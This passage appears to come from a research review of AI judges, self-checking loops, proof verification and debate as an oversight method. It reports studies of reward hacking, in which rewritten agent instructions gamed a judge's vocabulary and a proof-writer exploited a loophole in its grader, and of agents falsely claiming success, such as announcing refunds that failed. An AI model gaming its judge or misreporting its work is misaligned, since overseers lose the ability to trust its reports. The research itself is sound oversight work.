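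A judge that has committed to its own answer accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. The gap therefore can't exceed the share of questions the judge gets wrong, however persuasive the candidate's explanation is. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, that share is about 7%, and most of the judge's mistakes won't match the candidate's.

Some of the improvement may come from letting the judge write more before it decides. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the model that solved the problem without seeing the candidate answer could write up to 2,048 with reasoning enabled. Zhou attributes the difference to whether the judge sees the candidate before committing to its own answer, but these experiments also changed the token limit.

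Having the judge answer first fails when it can't solve the problem. In the programming test, answering first widened the gap from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, but narrowed it from 38 to 23 for the 8-billion-parameter judge. Lin and colleagues had found a similar threshold when they gave judges their own answers as a reference. On the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, this beat ordinary judging only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions. A judge whose own answer is wrong may also reject a right answer because the two don't match.

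The judge and the model must also make different mistakes, and the answers must be easy to compare, as numbers are. Essays and proofs are harder to compare because two good ones can have little in common. Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research and suggests that a judge might commit to a marking scheme or a set of tests instead.

Zhou used this kind of verdict as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy did not rise.

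### When a model's own labels work

Training can improve a model even when some of the labels are wrong. In a related method, the model is rewarded when its answer matches the majority vote of its own attempts, and no judge assesses its reasoning. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model this way. Its accuracy on competition problems outside the training set at first rose about as fast as when it was trained with an answer key. On one large, difficult training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By then the model was ending its responses with nearly the same answer whatever the question, which earns full reward because the attempts always agree.

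*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of such a collapse. A small model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another problem, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why the early gains are possible. Each training step adds up adjustments from many questions, so a wrong label matters little unless other wrong labels push the model in the same direction. Suppose 64 labels in a batch are wrong and each produces an error of size 1. The combined error is about √64 = 8 if the individual errors point in unrelated directions, and 64 if they all point the same way.

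Researchers compared how training would adjust the model under various rewards with how it would adjust the model under the answer key, using a measure that is 1 when the two adjustments have the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Reversing 20% of the correct rewards at random left the measure at about 1. Reversing 20% by a rule based on response length lowered it to 0.29, and reversing 30% this way lowered it to −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly away from the truth. Majority-vote labels scored 1.00 because their errors were scattered.

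A judge that rewards plausibility should make the damaging kind of error, because it favours the same style of answer on every question. The closest thing Wilson and colleagues tested was a separately trained scoring model, which reached 0.98. At that level a single step does little harm, and any damage would have to build up over many steps. Scattered errors also do harm. Before training, the majority answer of a 4-billion-parameter model was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 77.2% when the model trained on its own labels and 84.5% when it trained with the answer key.

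### Loops that change only the text

A model can drift towards its judge's preferences even when its weights stay fixed. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite college application essays over five rounds, while a second copy gave feedback and scores. The copy's scores rose and stayed high, but human readers' scores stalled and then fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

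A third copy, which saw one essay at a time without the earlier drafts and feedback, gave scores close to those of the human readers. The judge's scores were also much less inflated when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the history. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the marking scheme in the same way. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds.

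Inflated scores in a conversation do not outlast it, but developers also use judges to improve the standing instructions that an agent follows on every task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of such work, mainly on contract and compliance review. One model rewrote an agent's instructions, another judged the results, and the system kept changes that raised the score. In one case, the new instructions made the agent begin every explanation with vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The judge's pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses.

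Rewriting the judge's instructions did not improve it. At the start, its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 25 of 54 code repositories, and over four rounds of rewriting the number of matches never rose above 25. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score raised the number from 23 to 28. That gain is modest, and 39 of the 54 reference ratings came from a language model calibrated on human ratings.

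Wahi now lets simple mechanical checks reject a change the judging model has approved, but not the reverse. The checks catch instructions that break the output format or tell the agent to read files it should not see. Over about fifty rounds, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes, six of them because the agent's pass rate had fallen. For the free-form contract work, a model determines that pass rate.

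## A long-running agent whose progress is judged from its own reports

Wahi's mechanical checks catch faults visible in what an agent has written. But when an agent edits a website to attract customers, its files show only what it changed, and whether the change worked depends on the visitors. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how such an agent fares when its judge can see the visitors' response and when it cannot.

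### Three judges for one website

The agent edited the landing page, marketing text and signup steps of a small web application to get more visitors to sign up. Each run had six cycles. In each cycle the agent made a change, and a judge accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, and the system undid rejected ones. The agent read the judge's response before its next attempt.

The true outcome was the number of simulated visitors who signed up. A program measured four properties of the site: whether the landing page clearly invited visitors to sign up, how much data the page contained, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The program used a formula to turn these into a probability of signing up, which it applied to a fixed group of visitors. It reused the same random numbers throughout a run, so the count could change only if the site did. The program ran on a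 separate network that the agent could not reach, and Park and Choi tested this separation before every run.

The agent stayed the same throughout, and only the judge and its feedback changed. In the first arrangement, the agent judged itself, and the system accepted any edit that the agent presented as an improvement. In the second, the judge was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact differences from the live site and its own earlier verdicts, but did not see the number of signups. Its instructions were to reject changes by default, and they included a warning that decorative additions could make the page heavier and reduce signups. In the third, a program accepted a change only if the simulated signups rose, and it gave the agent the figures.

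Each arrangement ran three times, for 18 cycles in total. The counts in the table follow from the published rates. The signup figures are averages over the three runs, and the average starting figure was 33.3.

| | Agent judges itself | Stronger model judges | Measured signups decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted changes that lowered signups | 10 (56%) | 4 (44%) | 0 |
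| Improvements rejected | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Highest signups of the live site | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Signups at the end | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 30 of them (56%) signups stayed the same or fell. This share was the same in all three arrangements, so the differences in the table come mainly from which changes the judge let through.

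In the first run with self-judging, the agent removed two steps before signup, and signups rose from 33 to 47. A better headline and a clear signup button raised them to 95, and removing a verification step raised them to 104. The agent then tried three standard marketing techniques: a message above the button saying that other people used the service, an email field on the landing page, and a quote from a named customer. Signups fell by 6, 1 and 6, ending at 91, but the agent recorded six improvements in a row. Averaged over the three runs, the self-judging agent finished 19% below its best result.

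### A redesign that the judge approved

The stronger model was more careful, but four of the nine changes it accepted lowered signups. In one cycle, the agent added a list of benefits to the landing page and a styled banner at the top. The judge approved this as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but the additions made the page heavier and signups fell by 23. The judge could have worked out the page's size and text length from the files, but not how strongly these visitors would react to either.

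The judge also rejected 37.5% of the real improvements, including changes that gained 7, 15 and 16 signups. Some of these rejections might have been right on a real site. The change that gained 7 removed a verification step, and the judge objected that this would only add unverified signups, which the simulator counts like any others. It rejected the other two because it suspected the agent had broken some links. Working links are not among the four properties the simulator measures.

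Park and Choi describe the judge's verdicts as effectively independent of whether signups rose. The judge accepted five of the eight improvements (63%) and four of the ten harmful changes (40%), which suggests some skill, but 18 cycles are too few to tell. A judge that accepted nine of the 18 changes at random would accept at least five of the improvements about 32% of the time.

### Two controls

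Park and Choi argue that the judge failed because of what it could observe, not because of how well it judged. Their main evidence is a second task, where success was visible in the files. The agent had to meet five requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge made no mistakes on this task, accepting every change that met more of the requirements and rejecting the rest. When the agent judged itself, half of the changes it accepted still achieved nothing, even though it had the same list.

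The second task was also easier, since it involved checking five listed features rather than predicting how visitors would behave. Giving the judge the simulator's formula in the original task would have been a cleaner test, because the judge could already measure most of what the formula uses.

The other control tested whether seeing the signup figures helped the agent think of better changes. When measured signups decided which changes were accepted, the agent had received these figures along with the verdicts. Park and Choi ran this arrangement three more times, telling the agent only whether the program had accepted each change. The site finished with an average of 110.0 signups, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the figures. Individual runs varied widely, ending at 104, 104 and 122 without figures and at 92, 117 and 130 with them, so the figures may still help a little. Most of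 the arrangement's advantage seems to come from keeping harmful changes off the live site. In an early version of the experiment that left rejected changes in place, the arrangements could not be told apart by their final number of signups.

### From a simulated pilot to real visitors

The study is a pilot with one agent, one judging model and three runs per arrangement. When measured signups decide, there are no harmful changes by definition, so their absence is not a finding. The size of the other two judges' errors depends on the simulator's formula, and both judges would have looked better under a formula that rewarded customer quotes.

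Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error. Their draft plan counted as errors only accepted changes that left signups unchanged. By that definition every arrangement had an error rate of zero, because all the bad changes the judges accepted did harm. Counting harm as an error is clearly sensible, but it departs from their registered plan.

The idea for the experiment came from a real web service, where an agent ran for six weeks and 61 cycles. The agent judged its own cycles by whether they produced a new way of analysing the problem. It accepted all 57 that it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. Even noticing the lack of progress could count as a new analysis. When a separate program began judging cycles by outside results, the agent switched from analysing the problem to releasing changes. Park and Choi treat this case only as motivation,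 since it had no comparison group.

Real visitors also seem hard to predict from a page alone. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had a model pick the winners of 330 A/B tests from screenshots. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors and compares the results. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a subset of 159 tests, it scored 0.21 and the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.18.

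Judges with different models or prompts agreed at 0.74 to 0.88, which suggests that they tend to make the same mistakes. In one test, all 36 votes from two panels went to an interactive introduction, but the plain signup page had won. Fifteen human experts also scored at chance, so the task is hard for people too. Dooskin works for a company that sells such a judge, which makes the mostly negative result more credible.

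### Access to evidence and skill in using it

The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) concludes that a reliable judge must be able to seek out missing evidence before it decides. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by testing the same models with and without tools. Without tools, the models judged an agent's work from a record of its actions, while with tools they could search the web or inspect the files, databases and documents the agent left behind.

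The measure was F1, which falls if a judge passes failed work or fails good work. Access raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4. The best model without access, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1, so a weaker judge with access did about as well as the strongest judge without it. More rounds of inspection helped in every category tested, but more reasoning did not reliably help.

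A judge can see the evidence and still fail to tell real successes from false claims of success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents that announced a refund or a changed booking when the database showed that they had failed. Five models read the conversations, including the output of the agents' tools, and rated whether each task had succeeded. Advani measured how often each model rated a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false claim of success. Guessing would score 50%, and no model scored above 65%, even when some also had the full task specification.

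A simple classifier trained on the wording of conversations with known outcomes reached about 83% on new tasks, so the text contained clues that the judges missed. The judges tended to take an agent's confident closing message as evidence that it had finished the job.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by setting goals whose completion is visible in the record. In Claude Code, a programming tool, the /goal command keeps the agent working until a separate small model decides that a condition holds. That model reads only the conversation and cannot run commands or open files. Anthropic's documentation therefore recommends conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as passing a set of tests. Such a condition would suit Park and Choi's list of five requirements, but not their signup task.

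### Claims that become evidence

A judge can perform worse when it also sees the agent's own account of its work. *Don't Read the Log* (Xu, 2026) studied systems that generate video clips and have a model check them. Each clip was supposed to show a particular event, such as a woman drinking from a mug she had picked up. In 59 of 109 clips, the event never happened.

Three open-weight Qwen judges accepted 7% to 19% of these failures when they saw only the frames. They accepted 78% to 90% when they also read a log that listed the event as present. Telling them to use only the frames lowered acceptance to between 41% and 63%. Narration had a smaller effect, raising the 8-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate from 19% to 47%.

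Xu then simulated a repair loop on 36 failed clips. Whenever the judge rejected a clip, the agent could generate another, for up to four rounds, and human labels showed whether the final clip was right. The initial log contained only the request, the plan and a note that the generation tool had run successfully. Seeing this log, the 8-billion-parameter judge accepted 26 of the 36 failed clips immediately. By the end it had accepted a clip in all 36 cases, but only 10 of those clips (28%) showed the event.

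The agent had not tried to deceive the judge. It chose to generate a new clip all 13 times, although it could have added narration at a fiftieth of the cost. No repair strategy could have done better, because a clip that the judge accepts at the start never returns to the agent. If the judge accepts a share *α* of the initial failures, at most 1 − *α* of the clips can end up right.

When Xu withheld the log and the narration and showed the judge only the frames, the judge accepted 5 of the 36 failures at the start, and 31 clips (86%) ended up right. The average cost tripled because the system now replaced the failed clips. The plan and the "success" entry could not help the judge tell good clips from bad, since they were the same whether or not the woman drank.

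An earlier checker's verdict is only as informative about the clip as the checker is accurate. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 25% of the failures when it read the original log. Xu then added a smaller judge's verdict to the log as the result of a "vision check". With that addition, the larger judge accepted 69% of the failures, and the share of clips that ended up right fell from 75% to 31%. It would have accepted only 8% from the frames alone.

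Xu estimates how far the larger judge relied on the smaller one. Let *α* be the share of failures that a judge accepts unaided and *β* the share that an earlier checker passes. Let *p* be the chance that the checker's approval makes the judge accept a failure it would otherwise have rejected. If the two models' errors are independent, then

share accepted = *α* + (1 − *α*)*βp*

With *α* at 8% and *β* at 72%, the measured 69% gives a *p* of 92%. This is probably too high, because the original log had already raised the larger judge's rate from 8% to 25%. Using 25% for *α*, the same formula gives about 81%, which is still a lot of trust in a weaker model.

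The misleading log had little or no effect on newer commercial models. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 12% of the failures without it and 14% with it, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 showed no change on smaller samples. Xu still recommends giving each judge only the evidence that can answer its question, because a developer may not know how much a particular model relies on logs. For questions about the process, such as whether the agent wrote a plan before generating the video, the log is the right evidence. On four such questions, the smaller judge was right at least 89% of the time when given only the log.

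When agents pass text down a line, later agents also come to treat earlier claims as evidence. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), one model handled a claim at five successive stages. The share of outputs that still meant the same as the original fell from 74.7% after the first stage to 62.7% after the fifth, while a measure of unsupported details rose by half. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes agents that cited the right evidence in their reasoning but still adopted the previous agent's wrong conclusion.

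*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examines a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer agent working in sequence. Each receives only the previous agent's text, without the sources. In one example, the analyst calculated "an 8.3% YoY increase" from a figure the researcher had invented. Checking the finished text reduced the share of invented claims that survived only slightly, from 60.7% to 58.4%, because rewriting had removed the details needed to trace them. By the last handoff, no later check could catch nearly 90% of the invented claims, up from about 25% at the first.

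## Proof-writing pipelines that check their own work

A mathematical proof should contain everything a reader needs to check it, so a model reviewing one should not need outside data. Loops of writing and checking have had some of their best results on proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a single model write, criticise and revise proofs without web search, code or other tools. They tested this pipeline on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. It solved five of them with each of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5.

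Five complete solutions earn 83% of the marks. The evaluation project MathArena had the same models write 32 solutions to each problem and pick the best one for human graders. Gemini earned 31.6% of the marks this way, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

### From draft to acceptance

The pipeline has six steps:

1. The model drafts a proof. Its instructions put rigour ahead of the final answer and tell it to offer a partial result if it cannot find a complete proof.
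2. The model reviews the draft and improves it.
3. The same model, now instructed to act as a strict grader, checks the proof step by step and writes an error report.
4. The model reviews the report and deletes any mistaken complaints. This step is optional.
5. The model revises the proof in response to the report and returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a proof only if it passes all of five separate checks, and rejects it if serious faults persist.

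The grader sorts faults into critical errors and gaps in justification. Its instructions give the example of a critical error in which a proof infers *A* − *C* > *B* − *D* from *A* > *B* and *C* > *D* (5 > 4 and 3 > 0, but 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 0). The grader skips every step that depends on a critical error, but treats a step with a justification gap as true and checks the rest of the proof. It must not repair any faults itself.

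Besides adding criticism, the pipeline gives the model more time to think than MathArena's test did. Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft, and the second step gave it a fresh allowance. Huang and Yang also repeated the whole procedure until they obtained a solution. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of runs at up to 100 for an olympiad problem.

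An independent test supports the result. MathArena ran the published code on a 2025 contest for university students held after the code's release. Gemini scored 94.5% with the pipeline, which would have ranked third among the 434 human contestants, and 57.7% alone, which would have ranked 92nd.

Huang and Yang report from experience that the grader seldom missed a critical error, and that running it a few more times would very likely catch one it had missed, but they did not measure how often it was right. On Problem 6, which none of the three models solved, Gemini's proof relied on a false claim about where tiles can lie on a grid.

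### Why checking can be easier than writing

Writing a proof is harder for a model than rejecting one, because it has to find a complete route from the assumptions to the conclusion, and most of the ideas it tries may fail. It can reject a proof by finding a single bad step, and it can often judge a step from the few lines before it. In this respect, proofs resemble the SAT problems on which self-correction worked well. A separate grading task with a strict standard also helps, since the model can look for faults without trying to finish the solution at the same time. If the grader leaves sound proofs alone, the loop has a low harm rate, which raises the fixed point of the two-state model of revision.

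A program can check a SAT assignment mechanically, but a written proof can use a phrase such as "it clearly follows" to skip a step as hard as the original problem. Dang and colleagues argue that a grader can judge whether a proof is correct more reliably than how close it is to being correct. Without a known solution, the grader can't tell whether a gap needs one more line or a new idea.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested how well models grade olympiad proofs without a reference solution. The models had to sort each proof into one of four categories, from correct to incorrect. The best model, o3, matched human experts' grades on 54.0% of the proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched them on 44.3%. Both did well above the 25% expected from random guessing, but their grading was far from reliable.

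### Five checks and a blind spot

Repeated checks can make up for an unreliable grader if it misses different errors each time. In a hypothetical pipeline with five checks, a correct proof passes all five with probability 0.8, and each check misses the error in a wrong proof with probability 0.3. If the misses are independent, a wrong proof passes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

Now suppose that 5% of wrong proofs contain an error that the grader never detects, however many times it runs. The share of wrong proofs that pass becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3⁵, or about 5.2%.

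A reader who receives an accepted proof also needs to know how many of the attempts were right. Let *b* be the share of attempts that are right, *p* the share of right proofs that pass and *f* the share of wrong proofs that pass. Then

share of accepted proofs that are right = *bp* / (*bp* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

| Accepted proofs that are right | One attempt in 10 is right | One attempt in 100 is right |
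|---|---|---|
| All misses independent | 97% | 77% |
| 5% of wrong proofs have an invisible error | 63% | 13% |

In the last case, 1,000 attempts include 10 correct proofs. The grader accepts 8 of them, along with about 52 of the 990 wrong ones. Most of the proofs it accepts are therefore wrong, even though it rejects nearly 95% of the wrong proofs.

Running ten checks instead of five would lower the share of accepted proofs that are correct from 63% to 59%, assuming that one attempt in ten is correct and that false alarms are independent. About 5.0% of wrong proofs would still pass, but the share of correct proofs that pass would fall from 80% to 64%.

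Repeating the whole procedure until a proof passes is also risky. If a model cannot solve a problem and each run produces a new wrong proof, 100 runs have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one that passes.

Such blind spots occur in real research. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. A different system, OSVerify, then found an error and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. OSVerify has one agent look for possible errors in small parts of a proof and another decide whether each is real.

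### Measured error rates

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the rule that one objection is enough to reject a proof, using 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, graded by human experts. In a single reading, GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs. The published scores imply that it also accepted about 34% of the flawed ones, close to the 0.3 in the invented example.

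The model then read each proof whole, in halves and in quarters, unless the pieces became too short, and the proof was rejected if the model found an error in any reading. Three independent readings would have missed about 4% of the flawed proofs, but this procedure missed 18%. Some of the missed errors may have been small, because any proof with less than full marks counted as flawed. The procedure also accepted fewer correct proofs (85.0%). At these rates, if one attempt in ten is correct, only 34% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

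A majority vote among the checks barely helped, because several checks that miss an error can outvote the one that finds it. The stricter rule did better on the 2025 IMO problems. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points alone, 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the method that divides the proof into parts.

Some apparent false alarms identified real errors. Huang, Tang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that the experts had graded as correct but GPT-5 had rejected. They judged that GPT-5 had found critical errors in nine and minor faults in another nine, leaving two baseless rejections. Measured error rates may therefore make the best models look worse than they are.

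Research-level proofs are harder to check. Liu reports tests on solutions to problems from mathematicians' own research, using a deliberately weak model and allowing at most 5% of valid proofs to be rejected. OSVerify caught 58.0% of the invalid proofs, while a vote over 16 checks caught 35.9%. Training the agent that judges possible errors raised OSVerify's figure to 62.3%, so more than a third of the invalid proofs still passed.

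### Settling on a wrong proof

Huang and Yang's pipeline did much worse on another set of problems. For *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, human experts graded its solutions to 30 hard olympiad-style problems. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it earned 52 of 210 points (24.8%), compared with 37 for the model alone. Of the 15 extra points, 13 came from the 12 problems taken or adapted from the 2024 IMO and the 2025 US olympiad. On the 18 new problems, worth 126 points in total, the pipeline scored only 2 points more than the model alone.

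Yet for 28 of the 30 problems, the pipeline produced a solution that its own grader gave full marks in five separate checks, according to results cited by Dang and colleagues. An automatic grader with access to reference solutions judged most of these solutions completely wrong. The experts' total of 52 points allows at most seven complete solutions, so if they graded the same runs, at least 21 of the 28 accepted solutions were flawed.

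Dang and colleagues use the term "cognitive well" for a process that converges because the grader has stopped objecting, even if the main idea of the proof is wrong. The writer keeps correcting whatever the grader objects to, so the remaining errors tend to be ones the grader cannot detect. They also found that the writer was exploiting a loophole in the grader's instructions, so better instructions might have prevented some of the failures.

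To check a doubtful step, the system states it as a separate claim and asks fresh copies of the model to try to prove both the claim and its negation, without showing them the surrounding proof that made the claim look plausible. If one copy proves the negation, the next draft must use a different argument.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this method more than doubled the earlier pipeline's score when human experts graded the proofs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cost about $9 per problem and received 87.6% from an automatic grader. The system used no proof checker or answer key while solving the problems, so a closed loop can reliably reach correct proofs in some cases. But olympiad problems are carefully worded and have known solutions, which may not be true of research problems.

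### Seven hundred open problems

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tried a similar loop on 700 questions listed as open in a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their agent, Aletheia, used Gemini Deep Think to write, check and revise proofs in ordinary mathematical language. It returned 212 answers that its verifier rated as potentially correct, and mathematicians then graded them. Twelve were too ambiguous to grade. The table shows the other 200.

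| Human verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but missed the intended question | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct and answered the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier set aside 488 problems, which left the mathematicians far less to read. But it also passed 137 wrong proofs. If all 488 problems ended in wrong proofs that it rejected, it passed 137 of 625 wrong proofs, or 22%, which is more than four times the 5.2% in the invented example. The true rate is higher if some of those 488 problems ended in a correct proof or no proof at all.

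Eight of the 13 useful answers matched solutions already in the literature. The other five seemed to be new, although three settled only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues judged none of the five substantial enough for a research paper on its own. The number of apparently new answers fell from nine to five after further literature searches and advice from outside experts.

More checking by the same verifier would not have fixed most of the 50 answers that missed the intended question, because their proofs were valid. Some questions in the database were flawed as written. More often, Aletheia misinterpreted an ambiguous technical term because neither its writer nor its verifier had been given the website's definitions.

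In one case, the error came from Erdős. A 1995 paper asked for an infinite graph with certain properties but left out a condition on the graph's size, and the database copied the question accurately. Aletheia solved the question as written, which was easier than the intended one. Its proof also contained an invalid step, which the mathematicians repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

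### Proofs checked in Lean

A proof assistant replaces the model's verdict with a mechanical check. In Lean, for example, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel is a trusted external judge that accepts practically no wrong proofs, so a reader can trust an accepted proof even if the model rarely succeeds.

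This matters most on hard problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems to prove or disprove in Lean, with a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the others solved none. If 3% of ordinary written proofs were right, only about 32% of those the grader in the invented example accepted would be right.

A separate program, Comparator, checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement, leaves the definitions unchanged and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It then has the kernel check the whole proof again. Without these precautions, a model could redefine a term in the conjecture to make the conjecture trivially true. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which the check runs.

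Lean's library of formal proofs lacks many standard results, so a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a compromise in which models first write and check an ordinary proof, then a second agent translates it into Lean and fills any gaps.

Lean can check proofs that are far too long for people to read. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. According to Liu, he released it in Lean, and it is reportedly about 17 million lines long. In August, OpenAI had released solutions to ten open problems, all with proofs in Lean. But about half of the 722 manuscripts it released in October were unverified when they appeared. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

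The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Solvers to Research* that a translation into a formal language can be accepted and proved even if it changes the original meaning. OpenAI's September 2026 proof, which has about 230,000 lines of Lean, concerns a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow with an added force. Critics questioned whether its formal statement faithfully captured the informal one.

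Sometimes the original question has several reasonable translations. One Erdős problem uses the word "density", which has more than one technical meaning. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an agent that disproved one part of the problem under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. Both results can be correct, but a mathematician has to decide which one answers Erdős's question.

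*OEIS Open* (2026) points out that mistranslated statements may also be easier to settle, which would make them a larger share of solved problems than of attempted ones. Suppose 5 of 100 statements are mistranslated, and a model can settle half of those but only 3% of the faithful ones. It would settle about 2.5 mistranslated statements and 2.9 faithful ones, so nearly half of its valid proofs would be proofs of the wrong statement. The problem may be rarer in practice, since human reviewers found no mistranslations among 44 conjectures that an earlier system had settled.

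A person can usually check a statement and its definitions much faster than a proof. A program produced the Lean statements for 18 of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, and Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, compared each statement with the original question.

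## Debate before a judge

Judged debate is meant for questions that the judge could not answer alone and that a proof checker cannot settle. A proof checker works only on questions written in a formal language, and few questions can be written that way. Each debater wins by exposing the other's mistakes, unlike an agent in a peer debate.

The judge need not know the subject well, as long as it is right about the small point that the debaters still dispute at the end and lets that point decide the whole question.

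### Narrowing a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, models that train by debating copies of themselves should learn that honesty wins debates.

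In one example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument, so they never compare beaches or temperatures. A debater who abandons the line loses. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would be conceding that Bali beats Alaska.

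A judge can settle a large question by following a single line of argument. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first number is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice splits that range too, and Bob again picks the half with the extra prime. After at most seven splits, they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 99. The judge sees that 99 is 9 × 11, so Bob wins. For the primes up to a billion, 30 splits would be enough. The judge only has to check simple sums and test one number, while counting all the primes would take far more work.

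### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If a single model can give it a solution to check, it can also handle the class NP, which includes the SAT problems on which models successfully revised their answers.

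With two debaters, the judge's verdict answers a longer question. Is there an opening statement by Alice such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a further statement, and so on, that ends with the judge accepting her answer? In symbols, with *H* for the judge's verdict on a question *q*, this is

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the number of turns may also grow polynomially, perfectly played debates can answer every question in PSPACE. This class contains all the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves is one of them.

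The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) studies debates in which the side with the right answer can win with limited computing time, whatever its opponent does. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) examines how much of the transcript the judge has to read. For problems in a close relative of PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling that length adds a fixed amount of reading.

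Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy, and their one experiment was small. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from a judge. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The table gives the judge's accuracy with randomly chosen pixels and the share of images on which the honest program won.

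| Pixels revealed | Random pixels (%) | Debate, liar can change its answer (%) | Debate, liar commits to one digit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

The honest program had a clear advantage once the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, even though the experiment credited the liar with a win if any of the nine wrong digits succeeded. But neither program could lie about a pixel, so every move gave the judge true evidence about the image. Irving and colleagues say that debate needs some evidence of this kind, since two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin.

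### What the proposal assumes

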